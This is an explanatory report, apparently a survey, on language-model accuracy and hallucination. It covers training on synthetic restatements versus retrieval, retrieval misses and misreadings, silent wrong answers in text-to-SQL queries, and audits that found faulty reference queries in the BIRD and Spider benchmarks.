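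Han and colleagues made the restatements more diverse by telling the model that wrote them to focus on a particular question each time. This raised accuracy on QuALITY only from 67.0% to 68.2%. Mixing three styles of rewritten document made almost no difference, but mixing rewritten documents with questions and explained answers helped a lot. Even questions about medical records made training on the QuALITY stories more effective. The team interprets these results to mean that documents mainly supply the facts, while questions and answers also teach the model how to recall them.

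### How the gains grow with more text

The studies disagree about how much added text keeps helping. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy grew log-linearly up to 455 million tokens, and Lin and colleagues found that Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words, after paraphrases and generated questions had leveled off. When Han and colleagues tested EntiGraph, Active Reading and two other methods on QuALITY with up to 700 million tokens, all four leveled off below the accuracy of retrieval.

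Part of the difference may come from the amount of text per document. Lin's 4 billion words covered about 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million articles, or very roughly 700,000 words per article. Han's 700 million tokens covered 265 stories, or about 2.6 million tokens each, so Lin's curve may stop before the plateau. The teams also used different models to generate the text. Yang's team used GPT-4, and Han's used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Using a larger model to generate the text didn't help in Lin's experiment, where the 8B model scored 66.3% after training on text from an 8B model and 62.3% after training on text from a 70B model. In Han's experiments, a larger generating model helped with rewritten documents but hardly with questions and answers.

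When models were trained on the mixture of documents and questions, accuracy kept growing log-linearly up to 700 million tokens. The table compares these models with ones that use retrieval without this training. LongHealth is a test on long medical records.

| Benchmark | Model | Trained, no retrieval | Untrained, with retrieval | Trained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
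| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 70.1% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 76.7% | 73.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six cases, by 1 to 5 percentage points. The FinanceBench rows are based on only 150 questions, so a few different answers could change them. Combining the two methods gave the best result in every case, which suggests that a bank with enough computing power should do both.

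Training has practical drawbacks that these scores don't reflect. Han estimates that matching retrieval takes about 142 times as much synthetic text as original text for a model with 8 billion weights, and 813 times as much for one with 1.7 billion. If a product's terms change, the bank has to generate new text and train again, whereas with retrieval it only has to add the new page.

Larger collections are also harder to learn. When Lin and colleagues added restated versions of other Wikipedia articles, up to 16 times as many as before, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. A learning rate 30 times higher and a much larger share of ordinary pretraining text restored the accuracy, though the team can't explain why the ordinary text helps. They then trained an 8B model on restatements of all of Wikipedia. Its accuracy on the full SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above Llama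 405B's 17.1% but far below the 66% possible with a small collection. Its score fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on a school mathematics test and from 48.0% to 39.4% on a programming test.

### Accuracy and wrong answers

None of these results directly shows that the models hallucinate less. Lin and Han report only accuracy. If Lin's models answered every question, wrong answers on SimpleWikiQA fell from 84% with plain repetition to 34% with Active Reading, but the paper doesn't report how often the models declined to answer. On multiple-choice questions, though, a model that always picks an option makes fewer errors as its accuracy rises.

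Yang and colleagues counted false claims only in summaries that the models wrote from memory. When asked for more detail, a model trained on the original documents added many false claims and few important true ones. The EntiGraph model added more true claims with only a small increase in false ones, much as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

The studies also leave out questions that the documents don't answer. A model trained on a bank's current products might confidently invent the terms of a product that doesn't exist. This is plausible because Zucchet's small model became overconfident about unfamiliar people as it learned about others.

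### Missing and misread passages

Retrieval systems usually divide documents into short passages and search them by keywords, by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or by both. The search can miss the right passage, or the model can misread or ignore a passage that the search found. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) measured both failures and separately counted the questions that the models declined to answer. They tested three models with three search methods on three sets of 10,000 questions, searching 1.7 million Wikipedia paragraphs.

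The table shows results using search by embeddings for one of these sets, real questions people typed into Google. The figures are outcomes per 100 questions, calculated from the paper's published rates, and don't always add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Outcome | Apertus 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage found, right answer | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Passage found, wrong answer | 21 | 17 | 17 |
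| Passage found, declined | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Passage missing, right answer | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Passage missing, wrong answer | 53 | 33 | 24 |
| Passage missing, declined | 3 | 25 | 33 |

All three models got about 24% of the questions right, but Apertus gave wrong answers to 73%, Gemma to 50% and Qwen to 40%. The wrong-answer rates differ mostly because of what the models did when the passage was missing.

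The absolute error rates are probably too high. The scoring required an exact match with a reference answer, so it rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. The search also counted as successful only if it found the paragraph labeled as the source, even though another paragraph may have contained the same fact.

Looking up documents can fail because the system misses the evidence or because it answers wrongly despite having it, and neither failure is clearly more common in general. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) sorted 200 errors made by a system that can search several times before it answers. Missing evidence accounted for 32.5% of them, and wrong answers despite the right evidence for 31.0%. Another 24.5% came from the step that judges whether the system has found enough evidence.

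Models make more reading errors when questions require more reasoning. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) gave models the right passages from intelligence reports, so none of the errors came from search. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave flawed answers to 28% of the factual questions, 47% of those that required an inference and 70% of those about risks. These figures include minor flaws, and another language model graded the answers.

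*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports a far worse result for small models. On questions that a compressed 7B Qwen model couldn't answer alone, the model answered correctly only 14.6% of the time when given a passage containing the answer. Adding a passage also made it fail on 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without one.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem, since Lin's untrained 8B model reached 65.9% with the right document. Pandey, too, required exact matches, and looser scoring raises the 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey also searched a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia for passages containing the words of the answer, and found one for 75.6% of the questions. Many of these passages may mention the words in an unrelated context.

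### Guessing when the passages lack the answer

When the search fails, a model should decline unless it knows the answer anyway. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that retrieval made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the declined questions became right answers, but when the retrieved text was insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined.

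When the text was insufficient, the models still got 35% to 62% of questions right, from memory or by guessing well, so blocking all such answers would discard many correct ones. Joren and colleagues instead decided when to let a model answer by combining a check of whether the text was sufficient with the model's own confidence. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

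In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found the opposite effect on how often models decline to answer. They asked 27 models about the video game Minecraft, including 300 questions about features added after the date of the documents. In 38 of 40 configurations, a single search made models admit more often that they lacked the answer. For example, when asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Llama 3.3 70B invented a value of 8 points without retrieval (the correct value is 4), but declined to answer with it.

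The two results may be compatible. Joren's questions had known answers, so a model could reasonably try to piece one together from the text and its memory. Thakur's questions concern facts found in neither, and a passage that lists leather, iron, gold and diamond armor makes it easier to notice that the answer is missing. The two studies also tested different models, and Joren's date from 2024.

When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two further searches, the models reported missing knowledge less often in 30 of the 40 configurations, and average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

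Commercial systems can answer with few errors when the documents contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested retrieval products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai on 1,000 questions, three times each. The share of wrong answers fell from about 56% without retrieval to 2–3% with it.

The test also included 18 questions that the documents didn't answer, which the products should have declined. In 54 attempts each, CustomGPT.ai's product answered 9 times, OpenAI's 12 times and Google's Gemini 53 times. Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were factually correct, but the benchmark penalizes those too. A bank that wants answers only from its own documents would also penalize them, because its customers couldn't tell them from the 20 wrong ones.

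## A query that runs and returns the wrong number

A bank's documents can explain what a product costs, but to find out how many customers bought it last month, someone has to query the bank's database. If a model writes the wrong query, the database usually still returns a number.

### Three wrong queries on six orders

Suppose a small shop keeps its orders in this table, called orders:

| order_id | country | amount (€) | returned |
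|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DE | 100 | no |
| 2 | DE | 250 | yes |
| 3 | FR | 80 | no |
| 4 | DE | 50 | no |
| 5 | FR | 120 | yes |
| 6 | US | 400 | no |

Another table, order_lines, has one row for each product in an order. Order 2 contains a desk and a lamp, so it has two rows. The other orders have one row each.

The manager asks how many orders came from Germany, and a model writes:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE country = 'Germany'
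```

The table stores 'DE', so no row matches and the query returns 0. The right answer is 3.

The manager then asks for the total value of the German orders. The model now uses 'DE' but adds a join that the question doesn't need:

```
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders JOIN order_lines ON orders.order_id = order_lines.order_id
WHERE orders.country = 'DE'
```

The join produces one row for every order line, so order 2 appears twice. The query adds 100 + 250 + 250 + 50 and returns 650 instead of the correct total, 400.

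Finally, the manager asks what percentage of German orders customers returned:

```
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN country = 'DE' AND returned = 'yes'
                   THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) / COUNT(*)
FROM orders
```

The CASE expression gives 1 for each returned German order and 0 for every other row, so the sum is 1. But COUNT(*) counts all six orders, so the query returns 16.7%. The correct rate is 33.3%, because customers returned one of the three German orders. Adding WHERE country = 'DE' at the end would fix the denominator.

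None of these queries produces an error message. The database checks that the SQL is grammatical and that the tables and columns exist, and all three queries pass. It can't check them against the manager's question, which it never receives. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google call such queries "deceptive failures" in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026).

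A manager who knows that the shop has German customers will notice that the 0 is wrong. The other two results, €650 and 16.7%, are more dangerous because they look reasonable.

The causes also differ. The filter on 'Germany', like 'weekly' in the banking query, comes from missing knowledge of the stored values. The wrong denominator is an error of skill, since the question makes clear which orders to count. The join is also mostly an error of skill, because the model could have inferred from the two tables that an order can have several lines.

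### Six types of wrong query

Qu and colleagues sorted the hallucinations they found in model-written queries into six types. Three concern the schema and the stored values, and three concern the logic of the query.

| Type | Group | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema contradiction | schema | looks for a card set's language in a table that doesn't contain it | 30% |
| Attribute overanalysis | schema | returns the tallest player's height as well as the name | 49% |
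| Value misrepresentation | schema | filters on 'M' where the database has 'Male' | 24% |
| Join redundancy | logic | joins an extra table to find the type of a chemical bond | 15% |
| Clause abuse | logic | groups posts by ID before picking the most valuable one | 25% |
| Mathematical delusion | logic | calculates a percentage with DIVIDE, a function that doesn't exist | 17% |

The shares add up to 160%, so a single query can contain more than one type. In the shop example, 'Germany' is a value misrepresentation, the join to the order lines is a redundancy, and the wrong denominator counts as a mathematical delusion. Qu and colleagues describe a similar error by GPT-4, which had to calculate the percentage of customers who used euros on 25 August 2012. The model divided by all the customers in the database instead of those with a transaction on that day.

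A type's share is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The most common type, attribute overanalysis, often adds only a column that a user can ignore. The grouping in the clause abuse example should only remove duplicates, so that query probably returns the right post. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that a hallucination doesn't always cause an error, since a redundant join sometimes leaves the result unchanged. BIRD ignores duplicate rows, so a query can pass even if a redundant join repeats rows in a list. But if the query computes a SUM, as in the shop example, the repeated rows change the figure.

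The invented function DIVIDE is easier to catch, because the database rejects the query. Repairing only that fault, by replacing DIVIDE with a slash, would make things worse, because the query would then run and no error message would warn of the wrong result. SQLite, the database system that BIRD uses, drops the fraction when it divides one whole number by another, so the result would be 0 unless every payment in the example matched the condition.

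### How many wrong queries fail to run

Shen, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined far more queries in *A Study of In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*. They ran four text-to-SQL systems (MAC-SQL, DIN-SQL, CHESS and DEA-SQL) on the development questions of BIRD and Spider. These systems give detailed prompts to general language models, here GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, without further training. Of 12,340 queries, 4,602 were wrong by the benchmarks' scoring. The team sorted these by hand into 29 types in seven categories, which took about 840 hours.

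The categories are based mainly on what someone needs to recognize the error. One of the seven covers queries that the benchmarks marked wrong although the model was not clearly at fault, for instance because the reference query was wrong. The table below shows the 3,655 errors in the other six categories. A query can contain several errors. The last row combines 1,457 errors that the team could not classify with 120 of rare types.

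| Category | What reveals the error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | the database's error message | 73 | 2% |
| Schema | usually the database's error message | 316 | 9% |
| Logic | the form of the query | 75 | 2% |
| Convention | the schema and stored values | 485 | 13% |
| Semantic | the question and the schema | 1,129 | 31% |
| Rare or unclassifiable | varies | 1,577 | 43% |

Syntax and schema errors, which normally stop a query from running, make up 11% of the total. The share of wrong queries that fail to run is higher, because the unclassifiable group includes queries that would need a complete rewrite, and some of these don't run either.

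Shen and colleagues built an automatic detector that reads the database's error messages, and its results give a better estimate. It found 877 syntax and schema errors among 3,771 wrong queries. Even if each error was in a different query, only about 23% of the wrong queries failed to run, so at least three quarters were silent errors.

The proportion depends heavily on the model. When MAC-SQL was tested on BIRD, the detector found 39 such errors per 100 wrong queries with GPT-3.5 and 11 with GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but users get an error message for a smaller share of them.

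Even an invented column doesn't always cause an error message. In one subquery, a smaller query inside the main one, GPT-3.5 referred to a column called disp_id in a table of clients that doesn't have one. The main query used another table that does, so SQLite took the column from there without warning, which made the condition true for every row. Shen and colleagues also found that SQLite can treat an invented column name in quotation marks as ordinary text. Definitions of hallucination that cover only nonexistent names therefore include some errors that produce no message.

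Many silent errors come from how databases handle data. One query looked for the fastest lap in a table that stores speeds as text. SQLite compared the speeds character by character and ranked '91.610' above '257.320' because 9 comes after 2. Another query should have returned 1.416 but returned 1 because it divided one whole number by another. When asked how many molecules have a triple bond, a model counted the bonds instead of the molecules, so a molecule with two triple bonds counted twice, as order 2 did in the shop example.

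The most common silent error in the convention category, with 339 cases, was filtering on a value that the database doesn't use, such as 'legal' in a column that stores 'Legal', 'Banned' or 'Restricted'. In the semantic category, the most common errors were in what the query returns, often a wrong numerator or denominator in a ratio.

### Silent errors in newer systems

Several studies from 2026 confirm that failing queries are the easier part of the problem. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, the study of Oracle databases, almost all of GPT-4o-mini's ungrounded queries failed. After the system gave the model the current schema, only 13 queries failed, but another 174 ran and returned the wrong result.

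*Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) tested a system that lets Claude Opus 4.6 correct its own failed queries. Apart from queries that took too long, this fixed every failure except one involving an undefined column. It didn't fix queries that ran but were wrong because the model had misread the question, for instance by confusing columns with similar names, since these produced no error message to prompt a correction.

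Researchers disagree about which silent errors are most common. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* estimates that 60–70% of its 174 silent errors involved grouping or adding up rows at the wrong level, with wrong joins and wrong filters at 15–20% each. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) sorted 288 semantic errors from four other models and found 129 wrong filters (45%), 61 wrong aggregates or groupings, and 44 wrong joins. The databases and models differ, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere. A company would have to check a sample of its own queries to find out which errors matter most.

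The Oracle study calls its 174 silent errors reasoning failures that don't depend on knowledge of the schema, but they may still depend on other knowledge. For example, a model given every column in a customer table may still group customers wrongly if it has no information on whether the company counts a household as one customer or several.

### Missing knowledge or missing skill

BIRD's evidence sentences can be used to estimate how many errors come from missing knowledge. Errors that disappear when a sentence supplies the fact a question requires were probably caused by not knowing that fact. The figures below for GPT-4 and the human participants are derived from the BIRD scores reported by Li and colleagues.

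*AptMQL-Bench* (2026) turned BIRD questions into tasks for MongoDB, a database that stores nested documents instead of tables, and tested eight models with and without BIRD's external knowledge. The score used here accepts answers that include extra correct information.

| | Wrong without the knowledge | Wrong with it | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, BIRD | 27.6% | 7.0% | 75% |
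| GPT-4, BIRD | 65.1% | 45.1% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MongoDB | 52.3% | 35.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, MongoDB | 42.6% | 29.7% | 30% |

The added knowledge removed three quarters of the human errors but only about a third of the models' errors. People mostly get BIRD questions wrong because they lack a fact, while models often fail even when given it. Claude Opus 4.5 made far fewer errors than GPT-4, but the added knowledge removed a similar share of them. The databases and scoring differ, so this comparison is rough.

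Not all of the remaining two thirds come from a lack of skill. The evidence may leave out something else the model needed, and some reference queries are wrong. But few of the remaining errors come from invalid queries, since about 98.5% of the Claude models' MongoDB queries ran.

Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether knowledge of stored values helps. They had GPT-3.5 revise the BIRD queries it had written through MAC-SQL. One version of the revision prompt included the result of running the query, and another also included information about the values in the database.

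| Errors | Before revision | With the query's result | With stored values added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter values the database doesn't use | 59 | 43 | 33 |
| Semantic errors | 304 | 232 | 232 |
| Dropped fractions in division | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Adding the stored values reduced the number of wrong filter values but left the other errors unchanged. One would expect this if wrong filter values come partly from missing knowledge and the other errors mostly from missing skill. But 33 wrong filter values remained, so access to the right value doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

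The additional information also caused new errors. One correct query filtered on Maryland as a state, and the revision prompt included the fact that "Maryland" also appears in the city column. GPT-3.5 then changed the filter to look for a city called Maryland. In this version of the experiment, revising every query broke 8.1% of the correct ones.

### Using the knowledge a model already has

Qu and colleagues argue that many wrong queries come from the way researchers divide up the task. Text-to-SQL systems often ask a model to list the relevant tables and columns before it writes the query. Models have seen a lot of SQL in training but few such lists, so Qu's team expected them to do better if each step resembled something familiar. They call this task alignment, and their system, TA-SQL, has two steps:

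1. The model writes a draft query. The system discards the draft but keeps the names of the tables and columns in it.
2. The model describes the calculation as a series of short operations, similar to code for pandas, a widely used Python library for data analysis. It then turns these operations into SQL.

For the question about customers who used euros, the model first selects the transactions on the given day, then selects the ones in euros, and divides the number of euro transactions by the total for that day. Writing the steps separately helps the model keep track of the denominator.

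The table shows execution accuracy on BIRD's public development questions and on its hidden test set.

| | Development, no evidence | Development, with evidence | Test, no evidence | Test, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.90% | 46.35% | 34.88% | 54.89% |
| GPT-4 with TA-SQL | 50.58% | 56.19% | 54.38% | 59.14% |

On the development questions, GPT-4 scored 50.58% with TA-SQL and no evidence, compared with 46.35% with the evidence alone. Qu and colleagues conclude that making better use of a model's existing knowledge could be cheaper than collecting more. If so, missing knowledge only partly explains many of the errors that the evidence fixes, because a model can also avoid them without the evidence.

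This conclusion calls for caution. On the hidden test set, TA-SQL without evidence scored slightly below plain GPT-4 with evidence. GPT-4's 46.35% also dates from before September 2023, when BIRD's developers corrected errors in the development questions. According to BIRD's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, the correction alone raised GPT-4's score to 49.15%. If Qu's team tested TA-SQL on the corrected questions, the correction accounts for part of the gain.

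TA-SQL may also have given GPT-4 extra information. BIRD distributes a file of column meanings that Qu's team prepared. If TA-SQL used these descriptions and plain GPT-4 didn't, the comparison reflects that added information as well as skill.

The gains were smaller for most other models. With the evidence sentences, TA-SQL raised accuracy by 9.8 percentage points for GPT-4, but by only 2.3 for GPT-4 Turbo and less than 1 for the open model CodeLlama. Removing the step that uses a draft query to select tables and columns lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 3.8 for removing the step that plans the calculation as separate operations.

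### Scores since 2024

Text-to-SQL scores have risen a lot since these experiments. By July 2024, the best system had scored 71.83% on BIRD's hidden test set. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported 80.04% for a Google system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 72.8% for GPT-5.5, and about 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The 2026 figures come from Google.

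Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* that the top score on the leaderboard was 82% by August. They add that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 can score in the mid-80s but cost too much for companies that run many queries. The human score is 92.96%. Nearly all entries on the 2024 leaderboard used the evidence sentences, as did the people who set the human score, so these scores don't measure how well a system does when nobody supplies the missing fact.

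BIRD's questions are public apart from the test set, so models may have seen them in training. *LuthorSQL* (2026) tested for this with new questions about databases that appeared after the models' training data ended. A multi-step agent built on Claude Opus got 97.4% of these right, and about 80% of a reserved set of BIRD training questions. The high BIRD scores therefore don't seem to come from memory alone.

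The agent may have scored higher because the new questions were easier, although a much smaller model scored about the same on both sets, 63.9% and 63.2%. It may also have scored higher because the new questions had fewer faulty reference queries. Faulty reference queries lower a strong model's score more, because the model answers more of the affected questions correctly and the benchmark marks those answers wrong.

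Scores are lower on some newer tests. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) tests models on writing SQL queries that call AI functions on Snowflake, a commercial data platform. Models could explore the database and run trial queries before answering, but Claude Opus 4.6 still got only 70.3% of answers right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.1%.

### Errors that return in later steps

The studies above look only at finished queries. Moore and colleagues also checked simpler versions of each query to see whether an error was already there. They used a program to divide the reference query for each of 500 BIRD questions into steps of increasing complexity, 1,384 in all. For the shop, the steps might list all orders, then only the German ones, then only the German ones that customers returned. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each step, and five older models wrote a query for each question.

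The team calls an error in the final query recurrent if an error of the same type occurred in an earlier step, and emergent if none did. For each type, they measured how often it appeared in the final query when it had appeared earlier and when it had not.

Most types of error were more likely to appear in the final query if they had appeared earlier. Schema contradictions were common and recurred relatively often. Clause abuse recurred less often, but frequently appeared for the first time in the final query. Moore and colleagues suggest that a complete query offers more opportunities to add an unnecessary clause, though they didn't test this.

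In the main version of the experiment, the models didn't see their earlier queries, so they couldn't have copied errors from them. A repeated error must have another source, such as the same missing fact or misreading of the schema. A model that doesn't know the database uses 'DE' for Germany could write 'Germany' at every step that needs the filter. A repeated error therefore doesn't show that an early error caused a later one.

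In another version, the models did see their earlier questions and queries. This changed the accuracy of the final queries very little:

| Model | Without earlier steps | With earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.8% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.8% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| Mean | 38.28% | 37.56% |

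The mean differs by less than four questions out of 500 per model. The types of error changed more clearly. With the earlier steps in the prompt, most types became less likely to appear for the first time in the final query but more likely to recur. These two effects probably roughly cancelled out, which would explain the small difference in the mean. The model could build on correct earlier queries but also repeat errors from wrong ones, and nothing in the prompt showed which were correct. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the team didn't test what happens when the model sees only correct earlier steps.

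The accuracy figures come from comparing query results, but the team classifies errors using fixed rules, which can flag a correct query because its form differs from the reference query. In the shop, a query could calculate the right percentage of returned orders either by multiplying by 100.0 or by using CAST, which converts a whole number to a decimal. If the reference query used 100.0 and the model used CAST, the model's correct query would count as a value misrepresentation. Any extra AND also counts as clause abuse, even if it doesn't change the result. The rates of recurrent and emergent errors therefore partly reflect how closely a model's style matches that of BIRD's reference queries.

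## Faulty answer keys in the SQL benchmarks

The text-to-SQL error rates in the previous section are reliable only if the benchmarks' reference queries are correct. The people who wrote these queries make many of the same mistakes as models. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found faults in more than half of the questions they checked.

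### An audit by an AI agent and human experts

The team checked BIRD Mini-Dev, which has 498 distinct questions from BIRD's development set, and the 121 of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 questions that had public reference queries. Spider 2.0-Snow is a successor to Spider that runs on Snowflake and has about 800 columns per database.

An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 first examined each question together with its reference query. It ran test queries on the database, usually about five to eight, and wrote a report. Two of the researchers then independently checked every question the agent flagged, and all four team members discussed the cases where the two disagreed. Finally, the team looked for the same kinds of fault in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty questions that experts at the company Arcwise had reported earlier.

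The agent flagged 274 BIRD questions, and the researchers confirmed 228 of them. The table shows the final counts. A question can have more than one fault.

| Fault | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't match the question | includes the end values of a range that the question excludes | 77 | 37 |
| Query misreads the data or schema | looks up who edited a post instead of who owns it | 152 | 44 |
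| Wrong domain knowledge | treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, though it includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question | "doctor's diagnosis" could mean either of two columns | 78 | 18 |
| Any fault | | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

The Spider 2.0 figures describe the reference queries of August 2025, which that benchmark's developers updated in October.

These percentages are higher than the share of wrong reference queries because they also count faults in the questions and in BIRD's evidence sentences. The team released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev. The full correction changed 26.5% of the reference queries, according to *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026). The other version left the questions and evidence as they were and changed 16.1% of the queries.

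Whether some reference queries are faulty is a matter of judgment. For example, BIRD's evidence defines a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth. A reference query that uses this formula follows the instructions but returns some ages that are off by one year.

### The percentage of French cards

One BIRD question asks what percentage of cards without power are in French. The cards come from a trading card game. Slightly simplified, the reference query is:

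```
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN foreign_data.language = 'French'
                   THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) / COUNT(cards.id)
FROM cards JOIN foreign_data ON cards.uuid = foreign_data.uuid
WHERE cards.power IS NULL OR cards.power = '*'
```

The table foreign_data has one row for each translation of a card, so the join lists each card once per translation and drops cards that have none. The query divides 14,892 French rows by roughly 115,000 joined rows and returns 12.97%. But the database contains 31,053 cards without power, and 14,892 of them have a French translation, so the right answer is 47.96%. The annotators made the same mistake as the model that joined the shop's orders to the order lines.

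A model that counts each card once returns 47.96% and scores zero, because the original key gives 12.97%. This question was one of 12 that CHESS, a system built on GPT-4o, failed under the original key and passed after the team corrected only the reference query. For 11 of the 12, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one.

A wrong answer can also pass if the key contains the same error. SFT CodeS-15B, a smaller fine-tuned model, passed two questions because it and the annotators had both left out DISTINCT, the keyword that removes duplicates from a count.

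### Scores and rankings after correction

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu's team drew 100 random examples from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them, changing 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 evidence sentences. They then ran 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard on the original and corrected versions. The table gives the accuracy and rank of seven of them, and the mean for all 16.

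| System | Original | Fully corrected | Only reference queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1st) | 71% (7th) | 69% (13th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2nd) | 69% (11th) | 71% (7th) |
| GSR | 66% (4th) | 68% (13th) | 75% (3rd) |
| CHESS | 62% (7th) | 81% (1st) | 80% (1st) |
| TA-SQL | 59% (12th) | 70% (8th) | 74% (6th) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14th) | 75% (5th) | 70% (10th) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15th) | 52% (16th) | 58% (15th) |
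| Mean of all 16 | 62.4% | 70.5% | 70.4% |

On average, about 16 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The mean rose just as much when the team corrected only the reference queries, so the faulty queries, rather than the unclear questions, seem to explain most of the increase.

The rankings are less certain. The rank correlation between the original and fully corrected versions was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The team concludes that the leaderboard is unreliable. But with 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and 11 of the 16 systems scored between 68% and 76% after the full correction. A few answers can therefore move a system several places. GSR came 13th under one correction and 3rd under the other, so the corrected ranking isn't the true order either. Chance is much less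 likely to explain the 19-point gain by CHESS, which came first under every correction the team tried.

### Earlier and later audits

Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues had warned about BIRD's answer keys two years earlier, in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (2024). They worked with the Swedish bank SEB and checked all 106 development questions about BIRD's banking database. They found spelling mistakes, vague wording or other noise in 49% of the examples, and 22 of the reference queries were wrong.

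They also compared two elaborate prompting methods, DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, with a plain prompt, all using GPT-3.5. MAC-SQL did best on the original data, but after they corrected the reference queries, the plain prompt beat both methods. Some of the apparent progress in prompting may therefore have come from matching faulty keys. In the 2026 audit, by contrast, MAC-SQL gained from the corrections. That test used GPT-4o and different questions, so the effect of a correction on one system may not carry over to other models or questions.

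*NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find such errors, using 1,019 correct and 999 wrong queries. Six models judged whether each query answered its question. They were right 75% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4o caught 85% of the wrong queries but also rejected 31% of the correct ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 14% of the correct queries but missed a third of the wrong ones.

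The models were worse at naming the type of error. None of them ever identified a wrong type of join, and the best identified only 7% of errors with DISTINCT, the keyword missing from several of BIRD's reference queries. All six models are now old. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, combined queries from several newer models to detect faulty keys and reached an F1 score of 0.92 on 298 hand-checked BIRD questions. (F1 is 1 only if a detector flags every faulty key and no sound one.)

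The audits give widely different counts of the faulty questions in BIRD's development set. *MCI-SQL* (2026) adds another, from a team that corrected the questions by hand.

| Audit | Questions | Faulty | How the team counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | all 1,534 | 6.9% | GPT-4o flagged the queries and people confirmed them |
| MCI-SQL | all 1,534 | 27% | corrections by hand |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 at random | 34% | check by hand |
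| Zhou and colleagues | all 1,534 | about 37% | automatic estimate |
| Jin and Zhu | 100 at random | 48% | agent and experts, including unclear questions |

The lowest figure is best read as a minimum, because Liu and colleagues checked only what GPT-4o had flagged. The other figures differ partly because the teams set different standards for an acceptable question. BIRD's developers released a corrected development set in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found by hand.

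### Right by luck

The opposite fault is a wrong query that passes by luck. Suppose the shop's manager asks how many orders were worth more than €90, and a model writes amount >= 90. The shop has no order of exactly €90, so the query returns the right count, 4. Once a customer places such an order, the query returns 5, although the right count is still 4.

A reference query can return the right answer by luck. For a BIRD question about which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, the reference query sorts lap times stored as text. This works as long as every lap takes less than ten minutes. Jin and Zhu's team added a lap of 11:00.365, which text sorting ranks as faster than a two-minute lap because "1" comes before "2".

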